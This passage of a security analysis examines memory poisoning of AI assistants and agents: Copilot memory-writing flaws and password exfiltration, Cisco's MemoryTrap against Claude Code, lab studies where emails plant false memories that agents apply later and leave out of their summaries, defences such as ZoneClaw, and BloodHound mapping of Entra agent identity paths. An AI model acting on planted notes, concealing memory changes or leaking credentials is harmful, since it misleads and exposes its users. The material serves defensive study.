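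A careful user could catch the request, because its full text is visible in the link's address and again in the input box. Some assistants give the user more time to read it than others. Microsoft says these requests run automatically after the click. But according to *CoSnitch* (2026), a report from the data security company Varonis, an ordinary link of this kind only filled in the box in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, and the user still had to press Enter. A user who expects a summary may well press it without reading the whole request.

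### Fifty prompts from 31 companies

Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 distinct prompts aimed at assistants' memory, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts were designed to save whole passages of marketing copy. One prompt promoted a site with an address easily confused with that of a well-known site.

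The companies didn't need much skill. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including ready-made code for buttons and website plug-ins, whose makers promised to help sites "build presence in AI memory".

The 50 prompts are attempts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or how many recommendations changed. It says only that success varied by assistant and over time. The count is also a poor guide to how common the practice is, because the sample would include a website button only if somebody emailed its link.

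Microsoft illustrates the harm with an invented finance chief who clicks such a button, later asks the assistant to compare cloud suppliers, and commits millions to the one it was told to favour. The article then says "This isn't a thought experiment", but while the prompts are real, the contract is hypothetical. Few companies would sign a contract that size on an assistant's recommendation alone. A slight bias across many small questions is more plausible, and it would be very hard to trace back to a button.

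This could be called advertising, and Microsoft compares it to adware and to the manipulation of search results. Adware that changes a browser's settings is the closer match, and security teams already look for and remove it. Manipulated search results are visible to many people, and the search company can correct them for everyone at once, whereas a saved note changes the answers one person gets inside a private account, where nobody else can compare them.

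A map that covers only what an agent can reach shows no exposure here, because nobody entered a system or took a credential, and the assistant may not be connected to any company data. A team that ranked its agents by reach would put this assistant last, even if the purchasing department used it every day to compare suppliers.

Microsoft suggests searches security teams can run to find these links in email and Teams messages and see who clicked them. The searches can't show whether the assistant saved anything, so someone has to open the user's memory settings and read the saved memories.

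### Changes to Copilot

In its February report, Microsoft said that Copilot filtered known injection patterns, separated users' instructions from outside content, and let users view and delete their memories. It also said that several previously reported behaviours no longer worked.

At the time, Microsoft was still working on another report, which Varonis had sent in December 2025, about several flaws in Copilot Personal. One flaw let a web page write to the assistant's memory. The user only had to ask for a summary of the page, and the summary looked normal. In a demonstration, Varonis planted a note in Copilot's memory saying that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. Another flaw let a link run its prompt without the user pressing Enter.

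Microsoft fixed the flaws on 18 August 2026. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, Microsoft rated their severity 8.8 out of 10 and patched them on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. Varonis found no sign that anyone had used them in a real attack.

Blocking new writes doesn't remove a memory that somebody planted earlier. Varonis says Copilot's memories don't expire, and that a planted one survives a changed password, cancelled sessions and even re-enrolment of the user's device, which are the usual steps after someone breaks into an account. The user has to find the memory and delete it.

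Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, had similar weaknesses. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's write-up of a conference talk, describes a document with hidden instructions. Copilot returned a normal-looking summary of it and asked whether the information was helpful. When the user answered yes or no, Copilot saved the attacker's note to memory. From then on, whenever the user pasted a password into a chat, Copilot sent it to the researcher's server. Documents could also make Copilot delete memories, which might help an attacker hide what had happened. Microsoft reported the memory flaws fixed in December 2025 and closed the route for leaking data in March 2026.

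Embrace The Red suspects that the memory flaws were fixed with more model training and filtering of incoming content, and recommends a firmer rule. An assistant should save a memory by itself only if the user's message clearly asks for one, and otherwise should suggest it and wait. That would stop a hidden instruction in a document, but it might not stop the "Summarize with AI" buttons, because the message they submit does ask for a memory and the assistant can't easily tell that the user didn't write it.

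Microsoft appears to have added an audit log for memory changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which may give investigators more evidence. Embrace The Red pointed out that Microsoft's documentation still said in April 2026 that these changes produced no audit entries, but Microsoft's article on guarding AI memory, also from 2026, describes an audit log that records each update.

### MemoryTrap

Claude Code's persistent memory consists of notes about a user's preferences and projects. Cisco, the network equipment company, found a way to rewrite those notes, which its researchers named MemoryTrap. The attack begins with routine work:

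1. A developer asks Claude Code to set up a project that someone else has written.
2. Claude Code sees that the project needs packages from npm and offers to install them. The developer confirms that the project is trustworthy and approves the installation.
3. One package contains code that runs during installation. This is a normal feature of npm, and attackers have long abused it.
4. The code rewrites Claude Code's memory for every project on the computer and changes its global configuration.

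After that, the planted text influenced every session, including those on projects unrelated to the package. It also persisted after the computer restarted.

The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin each reply with a set phrase, and Claude Code followed it every time. Then they planted notes that presented insecure practices as requirements of the project's design. When they asked where to keep an API key, Claude Code recommended a source file that would be shared with the rest of the code. It advised against the usual safer places, offered to create the files, and gave no warning. In a public project, a developer who took this advice would publish the key.

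According to Cisco, the model followed the planted notes because the version tested put the first 200 lines of memory into the system prompt, so the model treated them as rules. Cisco published one example of the bad advice about keys and no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the notes produced such advice.

Some descriptions of MemoryTrap go beyond what Cisco's test showed. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, warns that a poisoned memory can pass to other users and to subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of a job. That could happen in systems where agents share a memory. In Cisco's test, the planted text carried over between projects and sessions on one computer. According to Anthropic's documentation, the notes Claude Code writes for itself stay on the machine where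 it wrote them. A colleague would not receive the poisoned notes through Claude Code's memory, but could easily receive insecure code influenced by them.

### What Anthropic changed

According to Cisco, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code. The release notes, mirrored in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.50*, don't mention the change, so the public evidence comes mainly from the researchers. In OWASP's article, the co-lead of its entry on memory poisoning, who took part in the research, calls the change "the right fix for the path we found".

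The change gave memory less authority, but programs on the computer can still write to it. Anthropic's current documentation says that Claude Code loads its own notes at the start of every conversation, and that the model treats them as context rather than as enforced settings. Claude Code puts users' own instruction files in a message after the system prompt, but the documentation doesn't specify where it puts its notes. The documentation also lists 2.1.59 as the earliest version that supports these notes. Cisco attacked an earlier version, so the feature may have changed in other ways too.

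It's hard to say how much safer users are. Cisco says the change significantly reduces the problem, but doesn't report asking the question about the API key again. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues later found in *Bad Memory* (2026) that instructions planted in a project's files could still steer Claude Code, depending on the model and the action requested.

A later version, 2.1.75, added last-modified times to memory files. According to Anthropic's change log, this helps Claude tell fresh memories from stale ones. It offers little defence against poisoning, because a note an attacker planted yesterday would look fresh.

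### Who has to vet a package

Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the machine, and therefore any program that runs as the user, so such programs may change Claude Code's settings and memories. It also said that the attack depends on the user working with an untrusted project, and that users are responsible for vetting what they install. Anthropic's security documentation likewise makes users responsible for reviewing code and commands before they approve them.

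Trusting programs that run as the user is standard practice, and locking the memory files would do little to stop an attacker who could replace Claude Code itself.

Most users can't do the vetting expected of them. A request to install packages doesn't show what each one will run, and a single project can bring in hundreds. In Cisco's test, Claude Code had also proposed the installation, which makes it look routine.

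Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a new project, as other code editors do. But Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes how earlier versions could run a project's code before the user answered. Anthropic fixed that in version 2.0.71. Claude Code still skips the question when it runs without a person present.

Isolation would help more than asking the user to be careful. Anthropic offers a sandbox that restricts which files and network addresses a command can use. If a developer had turned it on with tight limits, the package's code might not have been able to reach the memory of other projects.

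### What altered memory adds for an attacker who already runs code

An attacker who can run code as the user can copy keys, read private files, change source code and install a backdoor, so being able to rewrite an assistant's notes as well seems to add little. This objection is especially strong for Claude Code. Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to make coding agents overwrite their own memory files through outside text alone. That easier route therefore seems mostly closed, and an attacker will usually need some other way to write to the computer.

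Altered memory and ordinary malware that starts with the computer both last a long time, but altered memory doesn't need anything malicious to keep running. The package can finish its work in seconds and delete itself, and Claude Code will still load the planted notes in each new session without any contact with the attacker. However, the attacker receives nothing back and can't change the plan, so a backdoor is much more useful to them until someone finds it.

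Altered notes may also be harder to notice, because security software mostly looks for malicious programs and suspicious connections, not bad engineering advice. The notes are plain text that the user can open, but the user has little reason to do so. But the advice can do no harm until it reaches the user's screen or code. An experienced developer would probably question a suggestion to put a key in shared code, though perhaps not a subtler one.

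Assistants differ in how much they tell users about their memory. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) planted malicious instruction files in software projects. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages to the developer. Another assistant, OpenCode, mentioned it almost only in its reasoning, where a developer is less likely to look. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes an OpenClaw personal agent that saved a planted memory from an email and then left that email out of its inbox summary. Microsoft 365 Copilot, by contrast, displayed "Memory updated" in small type below the user's message.

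The best reason to map the notes is that they can survive a clean-up. If the developer learns that the package was malicious, removes it, deletes the project and replaces every key, the planted notes remain and will influence the next session. Wiping the computer removes them, unless the developer restores them from a backup or copies them back with other settings. A careful response team would wipe a machine on which an attacker had run code, but many developers working alone would just uninstall the package.

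Attackers have always hidden things in start-up scripts and settings, and these also survive a partial clean-up. Response teams know to check start-up scripts, but many don't yet check an assistant's notes. The attacker's advantage comes from that gap and will shrink as teams learn to look there.

Deleting the poisoned notes does not undo their effects. If Claude Code gave insecure advice for a month, the team has to review that month's code, which it can do only if it knows when the notes changed.

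An attacker who controls a developer's computer could insert a weakness directly into the source code, but colleagues might question a change that nobody remembers making. Altering the assistant's memory may avoid this problem. If the assistant recommends the insecure code, the developer adds it deliberately and can defend it when colleagues review it. Nobody has yet shown this happening in a real project, and Santos de Moura and colleagues found that their malicious files had no consistent effect on the security of the finished code.

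There is some evidence that criminals find altered memory useful. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk about malicious skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills. The skills changed agents' standing instructions and memory so that the attackers would keep influence over them. Attackers can do many other things once a user has installed a malicious skill, so their choice to alter memory suggests they thought it was worth the effort.

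For Claude Code, then, altered memory adds modestly to what the attacker already had. The objection hardly applies to Copilot, where the attacker needed only a link or a web page and no code on the user's computer. Microsoft also stores the memory on its own servers, so wiping the computer would not remove the planted note.

### Four questions about altered memory

The answers for the buttons assume that an assistant saved the company's request, which Microsoft demonstrated but did not count.

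| | Taken or written? | Would a list of reachable systems have shown the loss? | Would revoking access have ended the harm? | Would an ordinary node have captured it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Recommendation Poisoning | Written | No | No, and there may be no access to revoke | Yes for the saved note, less clearly for the biased advice |
| MemoryTrap | Written | Only the code that bad advice could weaken | Only while the agent remains cut off, unless someone cleans the memory | Yes, a file on a compromised computer |

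The "no" for the buttons is different from the gaps in earlier lists, which a team could have filled by searching further for the cloud keys that agents inherited or the passwords in support tickets. An assistant that isn't connected to anything has no such items to add, and the loss is in the answers it gives.

An ordinary node can still represent the saved note, as a record in the user's account that outsiders can influence. The path through it would look like this:

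company's website → employee's click → saved note → assistant's advice → employee's decision

The last two arrows are unusual for an attack graph because the company gains influence over a person but no access to anything. Security teams normally leave such paths off their maps, as they do search results and trade magazines, and for most assistants that's reasonable. It is less reasonable where staff rely on an assistant to choose suppliers or judge which software flaws are urgent. Varonis's planted note calling a vulnerability harmless could lead a security team to postpone a repair, and an attacker could then use the flaw to get into a system that does appear on the map.

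MemoryTrap can be mapped with ordinary arrows, because a node for the developer's computer already shows that an attacker who runs code there can change every file on it. Listing Claude Code's memory separately adds little to the map of the damage, but it gives the response team something specific to inspect before the developer starts work again.

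## Experiments on planting false memories

Microsoft could count the companies that tried to alter assistants' memories, but not how often they succeeded. Researchers can measure success in a laboratory, where they see an agent's memory before and after each attack. The attack success rates they report range from 0% to over 90%, and much of that variation comes from differences in test design.

### One email and a later conversation

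The strictest test comes from *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, a paper from July 2026. The attacker is an outsider who can send one email to the user of a personal agent, but can't query the agent, see how it responds or try again. The attack succeeds only if all of the following happen:

- The agent saves the false memory in a form it will use again.
- The agent's visible reply doesn't reveal the attempt to the user.
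- The memory changes the agent's behaviour in a later session, when the email is no longer in its context.

The researchers assume that users see the agent's replies but not its tool use, and don't routinely read its memory. That seems realistic for an assistant that people use through a messaging app.

The test set has 108 cases. Each includes an inbox of ordinary messages plus one hostile email, a false memory to plant, a later question meant to reveal its effect, and criteria for grading the answer. The memories are false facts or preferences covering five kinds of risk: health and safety, financial loss, information integrity, cybersecurity and operational disruption. A real mail server delivered the messages, and the agent had to fetch and open them itself. In some runs the user was present and asked the agent to check the inbox, while in others a scheduler started the check when the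 user was away.

The researchers developed their attack on 52 of the cases and tested it on the other 56. They used OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and their own agent, built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | Memory saved | Hidden from the user | Later behaviour changed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, user away | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| OpenClaw, user present | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
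| Claude Code SDK, user away | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Code SDK, user present | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |

The Claude agent saved fewer false memories when the user was present. OpenClaw saved them almost as often as when the user was absent, and they changed its later behaviour just as often. The full success rate against OpenClaw fell only because some of its replies gave the attack away.

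With the user away, the attack succeeded between 75% and 91% of the time on four other models. With the user present, the success rate on MiniMax-M2.5 dropped to 21.4%, although the model saved the memory in 98.2% of those runs. It tended to print its reasoning in the reply, where the user could read about the change. The researchers point out that training agents to work quietly makes it easier for an attacker to go unnoticed.

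Simpler attacks did much worse. Five handwritten methods never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, though a plain request worked on Grok 4.1 Fast in 78.6% of runs with the user away. The researchers also tried an automated search for better wording, but on only 20 cases. Its success rate was 40% on GPT-5.4 with the user away and 0% on Sonnet 4.6. In Mellafe Zuvic's benchmark, crude instructions similarly did worse than disguised ones against some models.

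The attack also worked on agents it wasn't developed for. When the agents ran on GPT-5.4 and the user was away, it succeeded in 80.4% of cases on NanoClaw and 82.1% on Hermes, two other personal agents. When the researchers replaced the memory files with Mem0, a database that finds stored notes by their meaning, the attack succeeded in 85.7% of cases on both OpenClaw and Hermes.

These rates probably overstate the danger of an arbitrary false memory. The researchers started with 200 candidate cases, put each false memory directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept only the cases where the agent then misbehaved as intended. Nearly half the candidates failed that check, so the test set favours memories that work, especially on that combination of agent and model. Each run also began with a clean workspace, without months of the user's own notes. The researchers did not model spam filters,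 though an email from a colleague's compromised account might well get past one.

### Defences against planted memories

The researchers tried three existing defences. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text for injected instructions, missed 91.6% of the hostile emails. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside material, still saved the false memory in 49.1% of cases. AgentDoG, which reviews the full record of what an agent did, missed 93.5% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% of those on the Claude agent. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a broader study, also found that defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

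The researchers also had the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. The attack's rate of full success on OpenClaw fell from 75% to 1.8%, because the agent usually disclosed the change. But the agent still saved the memory in 67.9% of cases, and the memory still affected later behaviour in 48.2%. The request helps only if the user reads the answer, recognises the problem and deletes the memory.

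OpenClaw itself marks text from emails as untrusted and tells the model to ignore any instructions in it, according to the security vendor IronCore Labs, which tested OpenClaw in April 2026. It's unclear whether this protection applied to the mail program in the July experiments. The July researchers said they would report their findings to the developers of OpenClaw and NanoClaw and to model providers before publication, but they don't include a response from any developer.

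A different approach lets the agent save outside claims but stops it from acting on them. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ZoneClaw*, divide an OpenClaw agent's memory into three zones: fixed policy, trusted notes and untrusted claims. They also divide the agent's work:

1. An observer reads outside material and files what it learns in the untrusted zone. It can't take any outward action.
2. A gatekeeper compares each claim with the policy and the trusted notes, and moves it to the trusted zone only if they support it.
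3. A planner and an executor carry out the user's tasks from the policy and the trusted notes alone.

Ma and colleagues tested the ZoneClaw defence against attacks that made an agent copy messages to an extra recipient or take information from the wrong source. The hostile content reached the agent through email, chat, a forum or a marketplace. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 runs across four models, including GPT-5.5. With ZoneClaw, they succeeded in six runs, and the agent completed the user's task in 458. On Sonnet 4.6, the false claims were still in the untrusted zone after 119 of 120 runs, but none of them affected a later task.

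Two further attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence, failed in all 30 runs. This is encouraging, but a determined attacker would try more than two designs. The prototype separates the roles through instructions and tool permissions rather than the operating system, so a flaw in the surrounding software could still let an attacker cross between zones.

The security company Forcepoint has proposed something similar but less strict. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, each memory would carry its source, a risk score, and a record of whether the user had confirmed it. If a new memory contradicted an old one, the agent would hold the new one until the user decided.

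### A shared agent for health records

An attacker may also be an authorized user of the agent. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, studied an agent that answers hospital staff's questions about patient records. All staff share its memory, which stores earlier questions and answers as examples for answering later questions. In the attack, an ordinary user tries to plant a false association between two patients, so that a colleague who asks about one patient gets the other's data.

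The study, from January 2026, builds on two earlier attacks. AgentPoison, from 2024, showed that planted entries could hijack an agent's actions, but assumed that the attacker had direct access to the memory. MINJA, from 2025, needs no such access. The attacker only asks the agent questions, worded so that the agent itself creates and saves the harmful entries. MINJA's developers reported that the entries were saved more than 95% of the time and changed later answers more than 70% of the time on most of their datasets.

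Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues suspected that these figures depended on the memory being nearly empty. They repeated the attack with 50 wordings, first on an empty memory and then on one with six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient. They also varied how many past entries the agent retrieved for each new question.

| Legitimate entries | Hostile queries | Entries retrieved | Success on GPT-4o-mini | Success on Llama 3.1 8B |
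|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six legitimate entries in memory were enough to defeat most of the attacks. The agent retrieved only the three entries whose wording was closest to the new question, so correct entries could displace the planted ones. When the limit was raised to ten, the agent retrieved everything in memory, and the attack regained much of its effectiveness. It still did worse than on an empty memory, probably because the correct entries gave the model good examples to follow.

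The researchers expect the attack to be much harder in a real hospital, whose system could hold millions of records. That may be too optimistic, because the planted entry competes mainly with entries about the same patient, and a newly admitted patient might have none, however large the memory. The study tested only one pair of patients, one question and two small models.

Its defences had mixed results. The researchers gave each proposed memory a trust score, based partly on a model's assessment, and saved only those with high scores. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 proposed memories, which kept out attacks but left the memory useless. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, all with a perfect score, and 54 of those were malicious because the model had rated well-worded attacks as trustworthy.

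### Why the rates differ

Two other studies from July 2026 help explain the spread. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) gave five kinds of memory agent a simulated working week of emails, meetings and calendar events before attacking them. The agents saved about 98% of the false entries and later acted on them about 60% of the time on average. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases, and false memories produced the attacker's intended answer 55% to 67% of the time.

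| | Who plants the memory | What the memory holds at the start | How the false content arrives | Success without added defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* | An outsider | A clean workspace | Through a real mail server | 48–88% on the two main agents, including hiding it from the user |
| Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues | A user of a shared agent | Nothing, or six entries | The user types it | 0–62% |
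| Torres and colleagues | An outsider, or someone who works with the user | Five days of office work | Simulated email and calendar events | About 60% |
| Ma and colleagues | An outsider | A clean workspace | Through email, chat, a forum or a marketplace | 78% |
| Gao and colleagues | A user, a tool or another agent | An ordinary earlier conversation | The researchers supply it as a message or tool result | 55–67% |

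The type of memory seems to matter more than the amount in it. Torres and colleagues' agents were easy to mislead even with a week of legitimate memories, whereas six entries protected the hospital agent. The hospital agent selected three entries by matching their spelling. OpenClaw loads its main memory files in every session, so a false note there doesn't have to be selected. Rewriting material before saving it can also remove part of an attack. Gao and colleagues found that a memory system that breaks text into separate facts was harder to poison than one that keeps whole passages.

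In Gao and colleagues' tests, false content from tools and other agents was more likely to corrupt later answers than false content from a user. This is a risk for assistants that read email, because a stranger's email normally reaches the model as the result of a tool call.

Some studies also define a successful attack more loosely than others. Ma and colleagues did not require the agent to hide the change, and their attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 97 of 120 runs, well above the July email study's rates for the same model. Their four scenarios also differed from the email study's, so the looser definition explains only part of the gap.

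Newer models were not reliably safer. Of the ten models Gao and colleagues tested, GPT-5 had the highest corruption rate and the older GPT-4o had the lowest. The rates in these studies may not hold for current products, because even the newest OpenAI model tested, GPT-5.5, has since been superseded.

Defences work better against some forms of attack than others. Gao and colleagues checked each new memory for consistency before saving it, which cut the success rate of attacks using a single false statement from 45% to 5%. The check worked less well against two other attacks. The success rate fell from 52% to 23% when the attacker spread the false information over several harmless-looking notes, and from 77% to 28% when the attacker planted a note that mattered only in a particular situation. Checking one note at a time can't easily detect harm that appears only when the agent combines notes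 or meets the right situation.

They also retested the January study's two defences and got better results than the original researchers. Screening inputs cut the overall corruption rate from 63% to 31%, and cleaning the memory cut it to 27%. Neither defence had much effect on ordinary tasks.

### An edge that holds only some of the time

On most exposure maps, an edge is either there or not. If an attacker has a working token, the service will normally accept it. A path through memory is less certain, because the false note has to survive several steps:

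P(success) = P(saved) × P(loaded, if saved) × P(acted on, if loaded)

When the hospital agent had six legitimate entries, GPT-4o-mini received the planted instruction in about 27% of tests and gave the wrong answer in about 7%, so it acted on the instruction about a quarter of the times it received it. With the user away, OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 saved the false memory in 54 of 56 cases, and its later behaviour changed in 49.

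Even a note that the agent always loads may have no effect. Ma and colleagues put a harmless writing rule directly into an agent's memory, and the agent followed it in 14 of 30 tasks. When the user's request contradicted the rule, the agent never followed it.

These percentages are the share of test cases that worked on particular agents, often with false memories that researchers had chosen because they worked, so a team shouldn't copy them onto its own map. They also aren't the chance that a given email succeeds. If each email had an independent 48% chance, at least one of two would succeed about 73% of the time, but an agent may reject one false memory every time and accept another every time. The figures are more useful for deciding which agents to test first, such as those that read strangers' mail unattended and save notes without asking.

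The path also has parts that last for different lengths of time:

outside sender → agent → saved note → later session → answer or action

Cancelling the agent's mailbox token closes the sender's route but leaves the note in place. A map should therefore give the edge from the note its own end date, the day somebody finds and removes the note.

When Gao and colleagues removed the planted entries from what the model received, 89% to 96% of the corrupted answers became correct. The lowest figure was for false information spread over several notes, and in that case the researchers removed all the notes together. An investigator who found only one of the notes might leave the rest of the attack in place.

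These studies did not measure how long a planted note lasts in normal use. Over several months, an agent might drop the note when summarising, or copy it from a daily log into long-term memory. Until someone measures this, it is safer to assume the note remains.

### Four questions about the experiments

| | Taken or written? | Would a list of reachable systems have shown the loss? | Would revoking access have ended the harm? | Would an ordinary node have captured it? |
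|---|---|---|---|---|
| False memory planted by email | Written | Only if the memory led the agent to act in a listed system, not if it only changed advice | No for advice, and for actions only while the agent remains cut off | Yes, a file or database record that outsiders can influence |
| Swapped patients in a shared agent | Written | Only in part, since the records database was on the list but its contents stayed correct | Only while the agent remains cut off, unless someone removes the entry | Yes, a database that every user can write to through the agent |

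The hospital case is the clearest example of what a list of systems can miss. The attacker needs only the access their job already gives them. The patient records never change, so someone who checked the database after a wrong answer would find nothing wrong. Cancelling the attacker's account wouldn't help the next doctor either, because the false association is in the memory that all the staff share.

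Ordinary nodes can still represent all of this. Security teams already map phishing emails, which also work only some of the time. Attackers who break into a mailbox sometimes leave a forwarding rule that keeps working after the owner changes the password, much as a planted note outlasts a cancelled token. An investigator who finds a forwarding rule can work out what leaked, because the rule does the same thing to every message it matches. A planted note is harder to trace because it may change one answer and not the next. Reading it shows what the attacker wanted, but the investigator also needs a record of the sessions that loaded it to find out which answers it affected.

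## BloodHound's map of Microsoft agents

BloodHound is a tool from the security firm SpecterOps that maps who could gain control of what through a company's accounts. It comes in a community edition and a commercial version called BloodHound Enterprise. SecurityBrief UK says it is best known for analysing Active Directory, Microsoft's long-standing system for managing users and computers.

The map is an attack graph. SpecterOps explains that its edges always point the way an attacker would move to gain more control. If a user belongs to an administrators' group, the edge runs from the user to the group, because anyone who takes over the user's account also gets the group's rights. A security team can search the map for the shortest path from any ordinary user to the most powerful administrators.

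On 28 July 2026 SpecterOps announced an extension that adds Microsoft's AI agents to these graphs. It covers agents that companies build in Copilot Studio, the accounts that agents get from the Entra identity service, automated workflows in Power Automate, and parts of the developer platform Azure AI Foundry. Kohler (2026), in *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*, described the extension as a preview, and customers had to request access. Nearly all public information about it comes from SpecterOps, which sells it.

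### An agent that uses its maker's account

A Copilot Studio agent can connect to services with the credentials of the employee who is asking or of the person who built it, whom Microsoft calls the maker. When the agent uses the maker's credentials, a service treats its requests as if the maker had sent them. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security firm BeyondTrust, says in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that agents use the maker's credentials by default.

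BloodHound represents the arrangement with an edge called "acts as", which runs from the agent to the account it uses. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) gives this example of a path:

employee → agent → maker → Azure resource

The employee has few privileges, and the resource in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, is sensitive. Each arrow comes from a setting that somebody had a good reason to choose:

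1. The employee may use the agent, because the company built it for staff.
2. The agent uses the maker's credentials, because the maker set up the connection that way.
3. The maker has access to the Azure resource and needs it for work.

This is a confused deputy problem in the narrow sense, and a reviewer could approve each of the three settings that create it. The employee's account would show no access to Azure, and the maker's would show only access that the maker needs. A reviewer would see the path only by looking at the three settings together, and they may be in different administrative tools run by different teams.

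The example may overstate what the employee gains. The "acts as" edge leads to the maker's account, and from there to everything the maker can reach. But an agent that can only search one document library can't change the maker's Azure resources, no matter whose credentials it uses. The extension records an agent's connections, so a team could check this, but Shamir doesn't explain whether the graph limits the path to what the agent's tools allow.

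The limit matters less when the attacker can edit the agent. A co-author may be able to give the agent new instructions or tools while it keeps using the maker's credentials. Shamir considers editing an agent potentially more powerful than using it, though his list of what the extension covers includes agents' owners and users but not co-authors.

Longer paths can run through Power Automate. An agent can start a workflow, which can start another workflow with its own stored connections. The decision to allow the request may then not involve the employee who made it.

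Companies could remove many of these paths by making agents use the credentials of the person asking. In a roadmap entry dated 2 July 2026, Microsoft (2026) said a control that would let administrators block makers' credentials was "in development". Later that month, Shamir wrote that Microsoft had introduced such controls, so it's unclear how many customers had them when the extension came out.

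### Public agents with private access

Some agents don't require a login, such as one that answers customers' questions on a website. If a public agent also uses its maker's credentials, the path starts with a stranger:

anonymous caller → agent → maker → private resource

Shamir calls this an anonymous-to-authenticated bridge. He says it violates the clean source principle, which holds that the security of a thing should not depend on anything less trustworthy than itself. Here the maker's account depends on an agent that anyone with the link can use. Again, one team may have approved public access and another the connection, without either knowing what the other had approved.

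This edge is more useful than the sceptic's general "can put text in front of" edge, which leads from almost everyone to any agent that reads mail. An agent either requires a login or doesn't, so this edge separates risky agents from the rest. But a stranger's text can also reach an agent that requires a login, and Shamir's coverage list has no edge for that.

### One blueprint, many agents

Entra creates agents' accounts from templates called blueprints. Each account has its own permissions but no credentials. When an agent signs in, the service behind it presents the blueprint's credential, gets a temporary token, and exchanges that for a token in the agent's name. Anyone who can add a credential to the blueprint can therefore sign in as any agent under it. Datadog Security Labs, the research team of a monitoring company, published the original research on what happens when an attacker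 gains control of a blueprint in its series *Entra Agent ID* in June 2026.

An ordinary application in Entra has one account in each tenant, which is an organisation's directory of accounts, whereas a blueprint can have many agent accounts. Datadog Security Labs put the maximum at 250 per tenant, but Microsoft's documentation applies that limit only to certain outside platforms and exempts Copilot Studio and Foundry, so the real number can be higher. The security firm Silverfort reported in *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* that by spring just over half of its customers' tenants had agent accounts, and almost half of those had more than 100.

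In a lab demonstration, Datadog Security Labs set up a parent company and a subsidiary with separate tenants. The simulated attacker controlled a parent company account that could manage agents, and found a blueprint in that company's tenant with no agents under it. But the subsidiary had used the same blueprint to create an agent that helped staff get back into their accounts. The attacker used that agent to take over the subsidiary's Global Administrator, the most powerful kind of account. A list of the agents in the parent company's tenant would have shown nothing at risk.

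Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) looked at who can change a blueprint. The firm ran roughly 460 tests of different roles and permissions, and 60 succeeded. Blueprint owners and holders of two administrative roles could make every change the firm tried. Microsoft bars agents from holding some powerful permissions, but Entra accepted 944 of the 1,041 that Compass Security tried to assign. The firm judged six of those dangerous enough to threaten a whole tenant. In one test, control of a blueprint owner's account was enough to become Global Administrator, because an agent under the blueprint held one of those six permissions.

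Datadog Security Labs' series doesn't mention a reply from Microsoft. Microsoft's documentation suggests that the company considers the shared credential a feature. It describes the blueprint as a container for managing large numbers of agents, and disabling a blueprint stops all its agents from signing in. Microsoft advises using a separate credential for each blueprint and avoiding simple secrets, which work like passwords, for agents in production. Microsoft did fix a different flaw, reported by Silverfort on 1 March 2026, that let administrators of agents take over accounts unrelated to agents. It completed the fix by 9 April.

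Microsoft's advice is harder to apply when the blueprint belongs to another company. Datadog Security Labs points out that the credentials then don't appear in the customer's tenant and that the customer can't change them. Sign-in logs can show that a vendor uses a simple secret, but not that an attacker has added a credential and is waiting to use it. The customer can choose which permissions to grant and delete the blueprint's local account. Drift's customers were in a similar position.

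The BloodHound extension draws the path from a blueprint to its agents, then connects each agent to the roles and resources already on the company's graph:

blueprint → agent account → Azure resource

### Drawing only what the tool can confirm

SpecterOps' rule is to leave out an edge until the extension can collect and check the information behind it. It draws "acts as" only after confirming that an agent uses credentials other than the requesting user's. At launch, this rule left several gaps:

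- who shares a connection, and which accounts a connection gives access to
- who may run a Power Automate workflow without being able to edit it
- Foundry's agents and their accounts, the connections and roles inside Foundry projects, and links from one agent to another

Some of these gaps resemble the extension's main example. An employee who can run a workflow that uses a colleague's connection is in much the same position as one who can use an agent with its maker's credentials, but the graph would show the agent and not the workflow.

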